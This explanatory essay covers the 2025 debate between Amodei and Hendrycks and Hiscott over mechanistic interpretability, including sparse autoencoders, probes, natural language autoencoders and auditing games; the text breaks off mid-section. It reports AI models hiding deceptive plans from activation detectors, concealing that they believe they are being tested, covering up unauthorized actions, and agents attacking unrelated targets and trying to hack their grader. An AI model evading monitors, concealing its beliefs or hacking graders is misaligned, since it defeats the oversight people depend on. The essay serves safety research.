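# Amodei versus Hendrycks on mechanistic interpretability: the 2025 debate

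## What the two essays disagree about

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer an AI model into parts and the steps by which those parts produce its output. Two essays published in the spring of 2025 disagree about its value. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that people can and must understand AI models from the inside before the models become very powerful. Three weeks later, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) replied that more than a decade of reverse-engineering had yielded almost nothing of use. They argued that researchers should instead study models at a higher level, using a method called representation engineering.

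Amodei, Hendrycks and Hiscott all favour interpretability in the wide sense, meaning any research that explains a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. They disagree about the level at which to examine models and how much to stake on mechanistic interpretability. Amodei would "bet strongly" that interpretability becomes a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. He also reports Anthropic's goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Hendrycks and Hiscott would let some mechanistic work continue with fewer resources, but they advise anyone planning for AI safety to assume that it will fail.

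### Why nobody can read a model's reasons from its weights

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The constants in that arithmetic are the model's weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets their values. It starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to improve the output, without favouring weights that a person could follow.

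Amodei contrasts AI models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and one of the first people to study systematically how neural networks work internally, often says that developers grow these systems more than they build them. Amodei compares them to a plant on a trellis, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the light but cannot predict the plant's exact shape.

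AI models are opaque even to people with full access to them. Anyone who has the weights can print every number and record every intermediate result of a run, which is far more than a neuroscientist can do with a brain, but people lack a way to translate those numbers into terms they understand. A single weight of 0.37 means nothing by itself, since its effect depends on how thousands of other weights transform the result. Hendrycks and Hiscott agree that models are opaque, and they stress the scale of the problem by noting that the weights of today's advanced models fill terabytes.

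### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with each input. At each layer they form a vector, a list of thousands of numbers with one entry per neuron.

A feature is a human-understandable concept that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A direction is a fixed pattern of proportions among the neurons, and the concept is more strongly present when the activations contain a larger multiple of that pattern. Some features correspond to a single neuron. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in image models that responded to wheels and others that responded to cars, and they could see that the car neuron took input from wheel neurons in an earlier layer. In language models, by contrast, Amodei recalls that the vast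 majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mix of words and concepts.

The accepted explanation at Anthropic was superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". An observer who sees only that neuron 1 is active cannot tell whether the concept is "cat" or "chair". A model can pack its concepts this tightly because any one sentence involves few of them, so their patterns rarely interfere with each other.

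A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network whose job is to undo the mixing. It rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the activation vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature on this input. The dictionary usually holds many more features than x has entries, but for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Training penalises the gap between x and the sum. It also penalises the total strength, which pushes the SAE towards sums with few nonzero terms.

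A small example shows why the second penalty is necessary. Take the three neurons above and add a fourth concept, "river", which raises neuron 1 and lowers neuron 2:

cat = (1, 1, 0), chair = (1, 0, 1), bread = (0, 1, 1), river = (1, −1, 0)

Suppose a sentence about a cat on a chair produces the activations (5.1, 2.9, 2.0). The sum 3 × cat + 2 × chair gives (5, 3, 2), which is close, but so does 3 × cat + 1 × chair + 1 × bread + 1 × river. When there are more features than neurons, many sums fit equally well. The penalty on total strength selects the first sum here because its strengths add up to 5 rather than 6. The remainder, (0.1, −0.1, 0), equals 0.1 × river. An SAE tuned to use few features would drop this trace of river, which loses information unless the trace is just noise.

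A person or another AI model names each feature after reading the passages on which it is strongest. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Nobody has a correct list to check these features against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, make this point about SAEs and add that they do not know whether a model contains a set of "true concepts" at all.

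### Circuits, probes and black-box methods

A circuit is a group of connected features that together carry out one step of a model's computation. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One circuit leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". Researchers can also use what they find to steer a model, which means adding a direction to its activations to strengthen or weaken a trait. In Anthropic's best-known demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude", researchers amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

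A linear probe is much simpler than an SAE. It is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one property from activations. For example, the researcher collects harmful and harmless requests, records the activations for each, and fits one coefficient per neuron so that the weighted sum is high for the harmful ones. In the toy model above, the coefficients (1, 1, −1) make a perfect probe for "cat" because they give 2 for the cat pattern and 0 for the other three. Applied to (5.1, 2.9, 2.0), they give 6, which is three times the value for the cat pattern, and the researcher doesn't need to know that the activations also represent chairs or rivers. But someone must decide in advance what to look for and supply the labels. Much of an SAE's appeal is that it needs no labels. Because probes take little compute and are well understood, they often serve as the baseline, the simplest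 existing method that a new method must beat.

Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning. Neel Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) lists several, including having a second model check the written reasoning for signs of bad intent, asking many copies of a model the same question to look for inconsistencies, and staging a situation that tempts the model to reveal its goals. These methods matter to the dispute because interpretability has to add something that they can't provide more easily.

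### Bottom-up and top-down

Suppose a research team wants to know whether a model is being honest. A team using mechanistic interpretability, the bottom-up approach, would identify the model's features and work out how they connect into circuits, to explain the steps that led to a given answer. A team using representation engineering (RepE), the top-down approach, would start from honesty itself and look for patterns across many neurons that stand for it. RepE finds and changes such patterns for high-level traits without explaining how smaller parts produce them. Both approaches read activations and use steering. The distinction is less sharp than the names suggest, because an SAE feature is also usually a pattern across many neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott nevertheless count SAEs as mechanistic, and Google DeepMind's team and Anthropic have used them that way, as a step towards taking the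 model apart.

### The authors and what they had invested

Amodei had done AI research for a decade, at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, when he wrote the essay. He says Anthropic's founders made mechanistic interpretability central to the company's direction from the start. Its interpretability team reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread (2024) that it had hired 10 people in 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025. When Anthropic raised $3.5 billion in March 2025, it named mechanistic interpretability among the uses of the funds, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic-Backed Goodfire Raises $50 Million to Access AI's 'Internal Thoughts'*. In April it joined a $50 million funding round for Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. PYMNTS cites a report that this was Anthropic's first investment in another start-up. In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to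 Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Amodei calls the field "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable.

Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to turn interpretability into a unique advantage, especially in industries where explaining decisions is particularly important, and invites competitors who dislike this to invest in the research themselves. Other organizations also work on interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists researchers from Anthropic, Apollo Research, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT among its authors. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, says the field had grown from a handful of people five years earlier to hundreds.

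Hendrycks is executive director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*. He also helped to invent representation engineering (RepE), the method that he and Hiscott recommend in place of mechanistic interpretability. He co-wrote its founding paper in 2023, which he calls "our paper" on the Alignment Forum, where he posts as Dan H. When Nanda and colleagues showed that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses a request, Hendrycks and his co-author Andy Zou objected that the RepE paper had already done very similar experiments. Hendrycks later noted that Nanda had agreed to cite it.

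AI Frontiers, which published the essay as a guest commentary, was not a neutral venue either. The Center for AI Safety supports the platform, which hosts debate about AI, and Hendrycks is its editor-in-chief. Hiscott is a staff writer there who, according to her profile, studied physics at Imperial College London and has worked in science communication for over six years. The essay's technical judgements are presumably Hendrycks's. One sentence begins "I have been pointing out limitations in interpretability for years", which fits his career but not hers.

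### The order of events

In March 2025 Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they were lowering the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), after SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. The decision was narrower than later retellings suggest. The team kept SAEs as a tool, said they might return to the subject, and planned to move to other interpretability projects, such as studying models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive. The newsletter version of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay says that Google DeepMind deprioritised mechanistic interpretability as a whole, while the version on the AI Frontiers site correctly says that its researchers deprioritised SAEs.

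Amodei published his essay on 24 April, a week after the news of the Goodfire investment. Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in early May (an audio version of his post is dated 5 May). Writing in a personal capacity, he argued that interpretability is worth having but will not make safeguards highly reliable. He first presented the post as a rebuttal of the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but corrected it after noticing that Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim. Hendrycks and Hiscott published their essay on 15 May.

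The known replies to the sceptics came from researchers other than Amodei. Christopher Potts (2025) addressed their objections on 8 August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a draft for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. Nanda's team moved further towards the sceptics' position around 1 December with *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda (2025) presented the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that the team can test on today's models.

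Hendrycks responded in a comment on the team's announcement. He thanked Nanda for changing course in public, and wrote that he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because of his own doubts about it. He thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that the AI safety community should ask why one approach had dominated for so long.

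## Amodei's case and the 2027 goal

### The argument

Amodei begins with the opacity of AI models. Because nobody understands a model's internal mechanisms, developers cannot predict which harmful actions it might take on its own, so they struggle to rule any out. He also attributes much of the risk of misuse to opacity. A company can put filters around a model that knows how to make a weapon, but there are a huge number of ways to trick the model past them (jailbreaks), and people discover each one only by trying it. If developers could see inside the model, they might block jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge it has. Opacity also limits more ordinary uses of AI. The law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, so they cannot use opaque models to make them. Models that predict DNA and protein sequences well often give biologists little insight into the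 patterns in those sequences.

VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher, calling interpretability "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour. A filter can work even if nobody understands the model behind it, and understanding a jailbreak does not by itself stop anyone from using it. Amodei makes a weaker claim than the one Kapoor rejects, writing only that these risks would be much easier to address if people could interpret the models.

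His case for interpretability is stronger when the risk is deception. Training might produce a model that deceives people and seeks power without any developer intending it, and such a model's behaviour is poor evidence of what it is like. Amodei compares questioning it to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, since the answer may be informative but nobody would rely on it. In April 2025 he knew of experiments in which models lied after somewhat artificial training, but of no solid evidence that a model had deceived people to gain power in a natural setting. He sympathised both with people who found the theoretical arguments for expecting such deception compelling and with people who did not. Looking inside models could settle the question, and he thought recent work on features and circuits had made that realistic.

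Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such systems work. He predicted that the field would have a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, that would work even on very advanced AI. He also set a separate target for his own company, Anthropic, to detect most model problems by 2027. The prediction about the field could still come true if Anthropic missed that target.

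By these dates, powerful AI may well arrive before the "MRI for AI". Even if powerful AI comes at the end of 2027 and the MRI in the spring of 2030, the gap is more than two years. Amodei makes three proposals to shorten it. He wants companies, universities and nonprofits to put more people on interpretability, and he particularly encourages neuroscientists to join. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposes requiring the tests, because the methods are so undeveloped that nobody knows what a law should require. Finally, he wants governments to restrict exports of AI chips to China, so that democratic countries gain a lead of a year or two and can use part of it to work on interpretability. That lead would not close the gap alone, so the plan also depends on faster research. Amodei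 adds that partial progress helps, because each advance lets developers diagnose somewhat more problems.

### Why developers should not train on the scan

Amodei wants developers to use interpretability the way doctors use an MRI, to scan a patient, prescribe a treatment and scan again. A footnote restricts this use by treating interpretability as a hidden test set. Machine learning researchers usually hold back some examples from training to test whether a model learned a general rule or just the examples it was trained on. In Amodei's scheme, alignment techniques such as learning from human ratings are the training set. Training may reward a model for appearing aligned when it isn't, so developers need a test that the model hasn't been trained to pass.

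Developers should therefore be very hesitant to train a production model on the output of interpretability tools. Suppose a network has three neurons, and a detector for deceptive plans computes a weighted sum of their activations with the coefficients (1, 1, −1). The model represents a deceptive plan as (1, 1, 0), which gives a reading of 2. If training penalises high readings, the model might stop making deceptive plans. But it might instead come to represent them as (1, 1, 2), which gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while its later layers can still use the pattern. Either change removes the penalty, so developers can conclude little from a reading of 0 after this training.

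Amodei also warns against scanning too many times during one production run, even when only people see the results. Suppose a scan misses a certain flaw one time in ten. A team that scans a single flawed model has a 10% chance of passing it. Another team changes the training each time the scan finds the flaw, but never removes it. If the team tries up to ten versions and the misses are independent, the chance that a flawed model eventually passes is about 65%. Amodei says that information about the test leaks into training much more slowly this way than through direct training. The warning partly conflicts with his comparison to medicine, because each round of scanning and treating makes the test less independent.

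### How far the 2025 evidence goes

If Amodei's estimate of a billion or more concepts is right, the 30 million features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most 3% of the total. The 30 million figure partly reflects a choice, since researchers set the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary before they train it. For detecting problems, which concepts are missing matters more than how many, because the 3% could include all of the concepts relevant to deception or none of them.

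The circuit that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin is a different kind of evidence because it shows the steps of a computation. If the model reaches "Austin" through a "Texas" feature, it is combining two facts rather than just repeating a memorised answer. Amodei also cites circuits that a model uses to plan rhymes when it writes poetry. Researchers had found only a few circuits, by hand, and he expects a model to contain millions.

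A circuit is only as informative as the labels on its features, and Anthropic's own team has since shown how these labels can mislead. In an experiment described in *Circuits Updates* (2026), researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and examined two features that both responded to the word "green". The two features were strongest on similar-looking passages and made similar-looking words more likely. Suppressing the first feature changed the model's answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect on the answer. The second feature turned out to concern the colour codes that web designers use, and suppressing it changed the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

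The team then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given question when suppressed, and the team asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and guessing would average 0.5. Claude scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when given the passages on which each feature was strongest, which are the usual basis for naming features. It improved to 0.355 when it also saw which words each feature promoted and which later features it connected to. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked about 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. Ten groups are a small sample, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

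The method of suppression raises another doubt. In these ranking tests, the researchers multiplied a feature's strength by a negative number. Multiplying by 0 would remove the feature, but a negative multiplier also adds its opposite, which may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. If a feature carried a whole concept, removing it should be enough to produce the effect. When an effect appears only with a negative multiplier, other features may carry part of the concept, or the multiplier may be disrupting the model. The same doubt applies to any circuit, including the Dallas one, if the evidence for it comes from negative multipliers.

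The exercise closest to the 2027 goal was an auditing game. A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to identify it. Amodei reports that multiple blue teams succeeded and that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. The tools can therefore contribute to an investigation, but Amodei mentions no comparison with equally skilled teams using simpler methods, which would be needed to tell whether the tools were necessary. The blue teams also knew that the model had a flaw, which auditors of a new model would not know.

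### What a scan can miss

In a reply of May 2025, Nanda accepts that a deceptive model could fool tests of its behaviour, but denies that interpretability avoids the problem. Its methods overlook some of what a model represents and misdescribe other parts, and researchers have no good way to measure how much they are missing. If they find deceptive reasoning inside a model, they have evidence that it is there, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could be sure it contained none.

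If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model, they could conceivably rebuild it from their explanation and run only the part they understand, leaving out any deception in the rest. But they could reproduce a model's activations without understanding them. An SAE's sum of features may closely match the activations while the exact strengths of those features carry information that nobody has interpreted.

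Nanda therefore treats interpretability as one of several imperfect defences. Suppose an interpretability check misses 20% of deceptive models and a black-box check misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of deceptive models pass both. If models that fool one check tend to fool the other, as many as 20% could pass both, and the black-box check would then add nothing. A second check helps to the extent that it misses different models, which is another reason to follow Amodei's rule against training on the scan.

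Nanda acknowledged in a correction that the two men's views are closer than he first thought. Amodei says in a footnote that he doesn't mean to imply that interpretability is the only tool for reducing risk. The 2027 goal also doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is free of deception, since a method could detect most problems and still miss some. But Amodei needs interpretability most for detecting deception, which could easily be among the problems missed.

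### Where the 2027 goal stands

Amodei does not define "most model problems", and Anthropic does not appear to have published a definition since. To judge whether the company has reached its goal, an outsider would need a list of problems, the share of them that interpretability finds and the rate of false alarms. Amodei comes closest to this when he describes a future "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including tendencies to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He calls this a long-run aspiration and gives no numbers. The date is also ambiguous, since "by 2027" could mean before the year begins or before it ends.

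Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into parts, but had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year before Lindsey's update, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

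One of Lindsey's reasons is that black-box monitoring may be getting worse. Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating. Claude and other models have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what in its situation led to the decision.

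The decline of black-box monitoring supports Amodei's view that behaviour is insufficient evidence, and does so better than the evidence he had in 2025. The shift is less favourable to the route he described, in which researchers would catalogue features and trace circuits until they had something like a full scan. Anthropic now says on its interpretability team's page that its early work mapped models' internal mechanisms and that it increasingly applies its methods to real models. Anthropic could still reach the 2027 goal without a complete map, because the goal concerns detection.

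#### Descriptions in plain language

One of the newer tools is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it, z. The second receives only the description and tries to recover the vector:

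h → z → ĥ

Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, so the first copy has to describe the activations as fully as it can. Like an SAE, an NLA needs no labels and can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Its output is text, which an auditor can read without first working out what each feature means.

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters because a model might behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated these findings with independent methods. They also ran a benchmark in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with NLAs outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. Amodei's account of the 2025 auditing game includes no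 such comparison with baselines.

The main weakness of NLAs is that their descriptions contain fabricated details. A description is rewarded for helping the second copy recover the vector, whether or not it is true. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that NLA descriptions contain verifiably false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that does not fall with training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that with more training, the descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but contain more unsupported details. Chen proposes rewarding a description for the whole range of activations that would fit it, not only for the single vector. In tests on three model families, this curbed the growth of unsupported details and kept the gain in usefulness.

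Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs on tasks closer to an auditor's work, such as recognising that a hint had misled a model or that a model had silently fabricated something. Mossing had also worked on the original method. Their changes, which include using several of the model's layers at once, improved the results and reduced false claims. Every score rose early in training, but some fell again after long training, so developers can't count on longer training to make NLAs reliable. Anyone can check an NLA's claims about the text by reading it, but errors about beliefs the model never expressed are harder to catch. Auditors need NLAs mostly for those beliefs, so they have to confirm what they find by other means, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6.

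#### Detecting harmful text and hidden knowledge

Simpler tools often still work better for problems that developers can specify in advance. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

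Another of their results supports Amodei's claim that looking inside a model can reveal its dangerous knowledge. Some developers try to make a model "unlearn" hazardous material by training it further. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Such a model does badly on a test of hazardous knowledge but still holds the facts. They used the neurons to help show how the methods hid the knowledge.

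### Amodei's call for more time

In 2025 Amodei doubted that AI companies would slow down to address risks, even within democratic countries, and compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe. By September 2026 he was asking them to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He argued that even an extra year or two, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

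In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reports that Amodei says the extra time would benefit four areas: interpretability, alignment, testing and sound day-to-day operation, which includes monitoring AI systems and isolating them from the outside world. Ball also reports that Amodei now likens interpretability to an fMRI scan of an AI's brain. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it, and also on how carefully they train it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

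Amodei had expected interpretability to play a larger part in this change of course. In 2025 he wrote that truly compelling evidence of danger might make a slowdown just barely possible, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such a "smoking gun". But the incident that helped change his mind alarmed him because of what the agents did.

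## The case against reverse-engineering AI models

In their AI Frontiers essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott give theoretical reasons to expect mechanistic interpretability to fail, then argue that the field's track record confirms them. The theoretical reasons concern the size and complexity of models, so they would still apply if the tools improved. The track record can change, and parts of it have since May 2025.

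### Models as complex systems

Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI models are complex systems, in which a huge number of components are weakly connected and the whole behaves in ways that no single component does. They think researchers should therefore begin with a model's high-level properties. Meteorologists forecast the weather without tracing every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that people often cannot explain their own choices. A driver who takes one parking space over the next may be responding to many influences too slight to name. If a model's decisions arise in the same way, the model may contain no step-by-step reasoning for researchers to recover.

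Potts, who answers sceptics in general without naming Hendrycks or Hiscott, argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Potts adds that biologists don't seem daunted by the harder task of understanding life.

Potts's reply overstates how much people designed, since training set the weights, and a deterministic system can still be complex. The reply is stronger if it is about access, because a researcher can rerun a model on the same input, change one activation and measure exactly what difference it makes, which no meteorologist can do with the atmosphere. Biology also has no single correct level of study. Sickle-cell disease affects the whole body, yet biologists traced it to a change in one letter of DNA. The circuit from Dallas to Austin suggests that some model behavior has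 compact causes too, though a few circuits are not enough evidence that most of a model works this way.

### A terabyte in a paragraph

Researchers want an explanation that covers a huge model in detail but is short enough for a person to hold in mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil terabytes of weights into less than a kilobyte, about a paragraph of text. The explanation would have to be more than a billion times smaller than the model. If such an explanation existed, they argue, developers could probably build a far smaller model that worked just as well.

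That last step doesn't follow, because an explanation of how something works can leave out most of its contents. One sentence can explain how to find a number in a phone book, but that sentence can't replace the phone book. A paragraph is also a strict limit, since engineers maintain programs that are far too long to memorise, and they do it by consulting the part they need.

Safety researchers often ask a narrower question, such as whether a model believes it is being tested, which has a yes-or-no answer however large the model is. Smith and colleagues write that a decent approximation of a model's computation might be good enough for several important goals, including detecting deception. In the discussion under their post, Sam Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. He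 contrasted this view with "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes. The argument from size is a serious objection to enumerative safety, and it also applies to any attempt to show that a model contains no deceptive reasoning.

### The rare cases

Any short explanation keeps the main patterns and drops exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that this is especially harmful for safety, because much of a model's complexity exists to handle unusual cases, and the risks often arise there.

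An experiment in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, supports them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 features of their own, so they knew what an SAE ought to find. About 20 features were active at a time. In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features appeared in about 1 example in 16 and the rarest in about 1 in 316,000. Four leading types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally be considered a good result. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

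SAE training reduces an average error. If the rarest and most common features are equally strong when active, the rarest contributes about 20,000 times less to that average, so leaving it out barely increases the error.

These percentages do not apply to real models, whose true features nobody knows. The results also depend heavily on the type of SAE. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types recovered almost none. Real concepts tend to occur together and form hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built both properties into a larger test with 16,384 features, and no type of SAE that they tried performed perfectly.

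Researchers can help an SAE learn a rare concept by training it on text full of that concept, but they must then know in advance what they are looking for, which removes much of an SAE's appeal. Black-box methods have a similar weakness, because a tester may never try the input that triggers a rare behaviour. The argument therefore gives reason to distrust an all-clear from any single method, but it does not favour the alternatives to mechanistic interpretability.

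### Five examples from the record

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Two of their five examples come from research on image classifiers. Feature visualisation, introduced in 2015, shows what kind of image activates a given neuron most strongly. Some neurons seemed to respond to a recognisable feature such as whiskers, but many of the images were hard to interpret, and neurons often responded to several unrelated things. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision. Researchers found that one method's maps barely changed when they set layers of the model to random values, so the maps could not have shown what the model had learned. This is a fair example of hype, but saliency maps do not identify the neurons and circuits responsible for a task, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability as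 Hendrycks and Hiscott define it.

The examples from language models are closer to current practice. In 2021, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, and saw a clear pattern that vanished on a different dataset. Researchers still name features after the passages that activate them most strongly, so these names may be misleading in the same way. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team looked for the circuit behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. After months of work, they found a group of components that seemed to be involved, but these performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Better tools have since made such searches faster, but the resulting explanations can still be incomplete.

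Hendrycks and Hiscott's fifth example is sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the field's leading method when they wrote. Their main evidence against SAEs is an experiment at Google DeepMind.

### DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were eventually going to serve ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. A linear probe can use every entry in the activation vector, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. They hoped that a probe restricted to a few SAE features would have to rely on the relevant concepts, and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

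The training set for the probes had 4,046 examples. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, and some harmless ones quoted a harmful text but asked only how many words it contained. The main test used 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which differed in kind from the training examples. They came from other datasets and included new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as listing synonyms for the key words of a harmful text.

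The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A probe that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probes fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to excel. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

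One reason seems to be that the SAE discarded information relevant to harmful intent. The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, the sum of features that approximates the original activations. On familiar examples, these probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar examples they scored 0.048 lower.

SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes appeared to detect question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team removed such clues before the final comparison. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Smith and colleagues think simpler methods might have found the same clues.

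#### What the experiment tested

Marks argues that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not how well SAEs decompose a model. In Marks's view, even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not yield probes that cope better with unfamiliar data. A commenter on the post by Smith and colleagues added that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the human one, so an SAE could capture the model's version accurately and still perform worse than a probe trained on human labels. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse.

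Nanda answered that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs because it implied that they had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a single concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He added that the experiment was only one of his reasons, since other attempts to use SAEs had failed and the few successes seemed contrived or involved only discovering hypotheses.

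Marks is right that the experiment cannot measure the quality of a decomposition, but the objection does little to defend mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Marks thinks that when a simple method beats SAEs, it usually means interpretability in general is less necessary than researchers believed. Marks drew that conclusion from Anthropic's auditing game, in which searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline. Amodei had cited the same game as evidence that interpretability tools were becoming useful.

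Smith and colleagues limited their conclusion to SAEs. Hendrycks and Hiscott report this correctly in the body of the AI Frontiers newsletter, though its opening suggests otherwise.

### Trained features and random ones

Researchers discredited some saliency maps by replacing what a model had learned with random values, and the same test can be used on SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a smaller Gemma model while holding some of the SAEs' components at or near their random starting values. In the mildest version, each feature's direction could change during training but had to stay close to its random starting direction.

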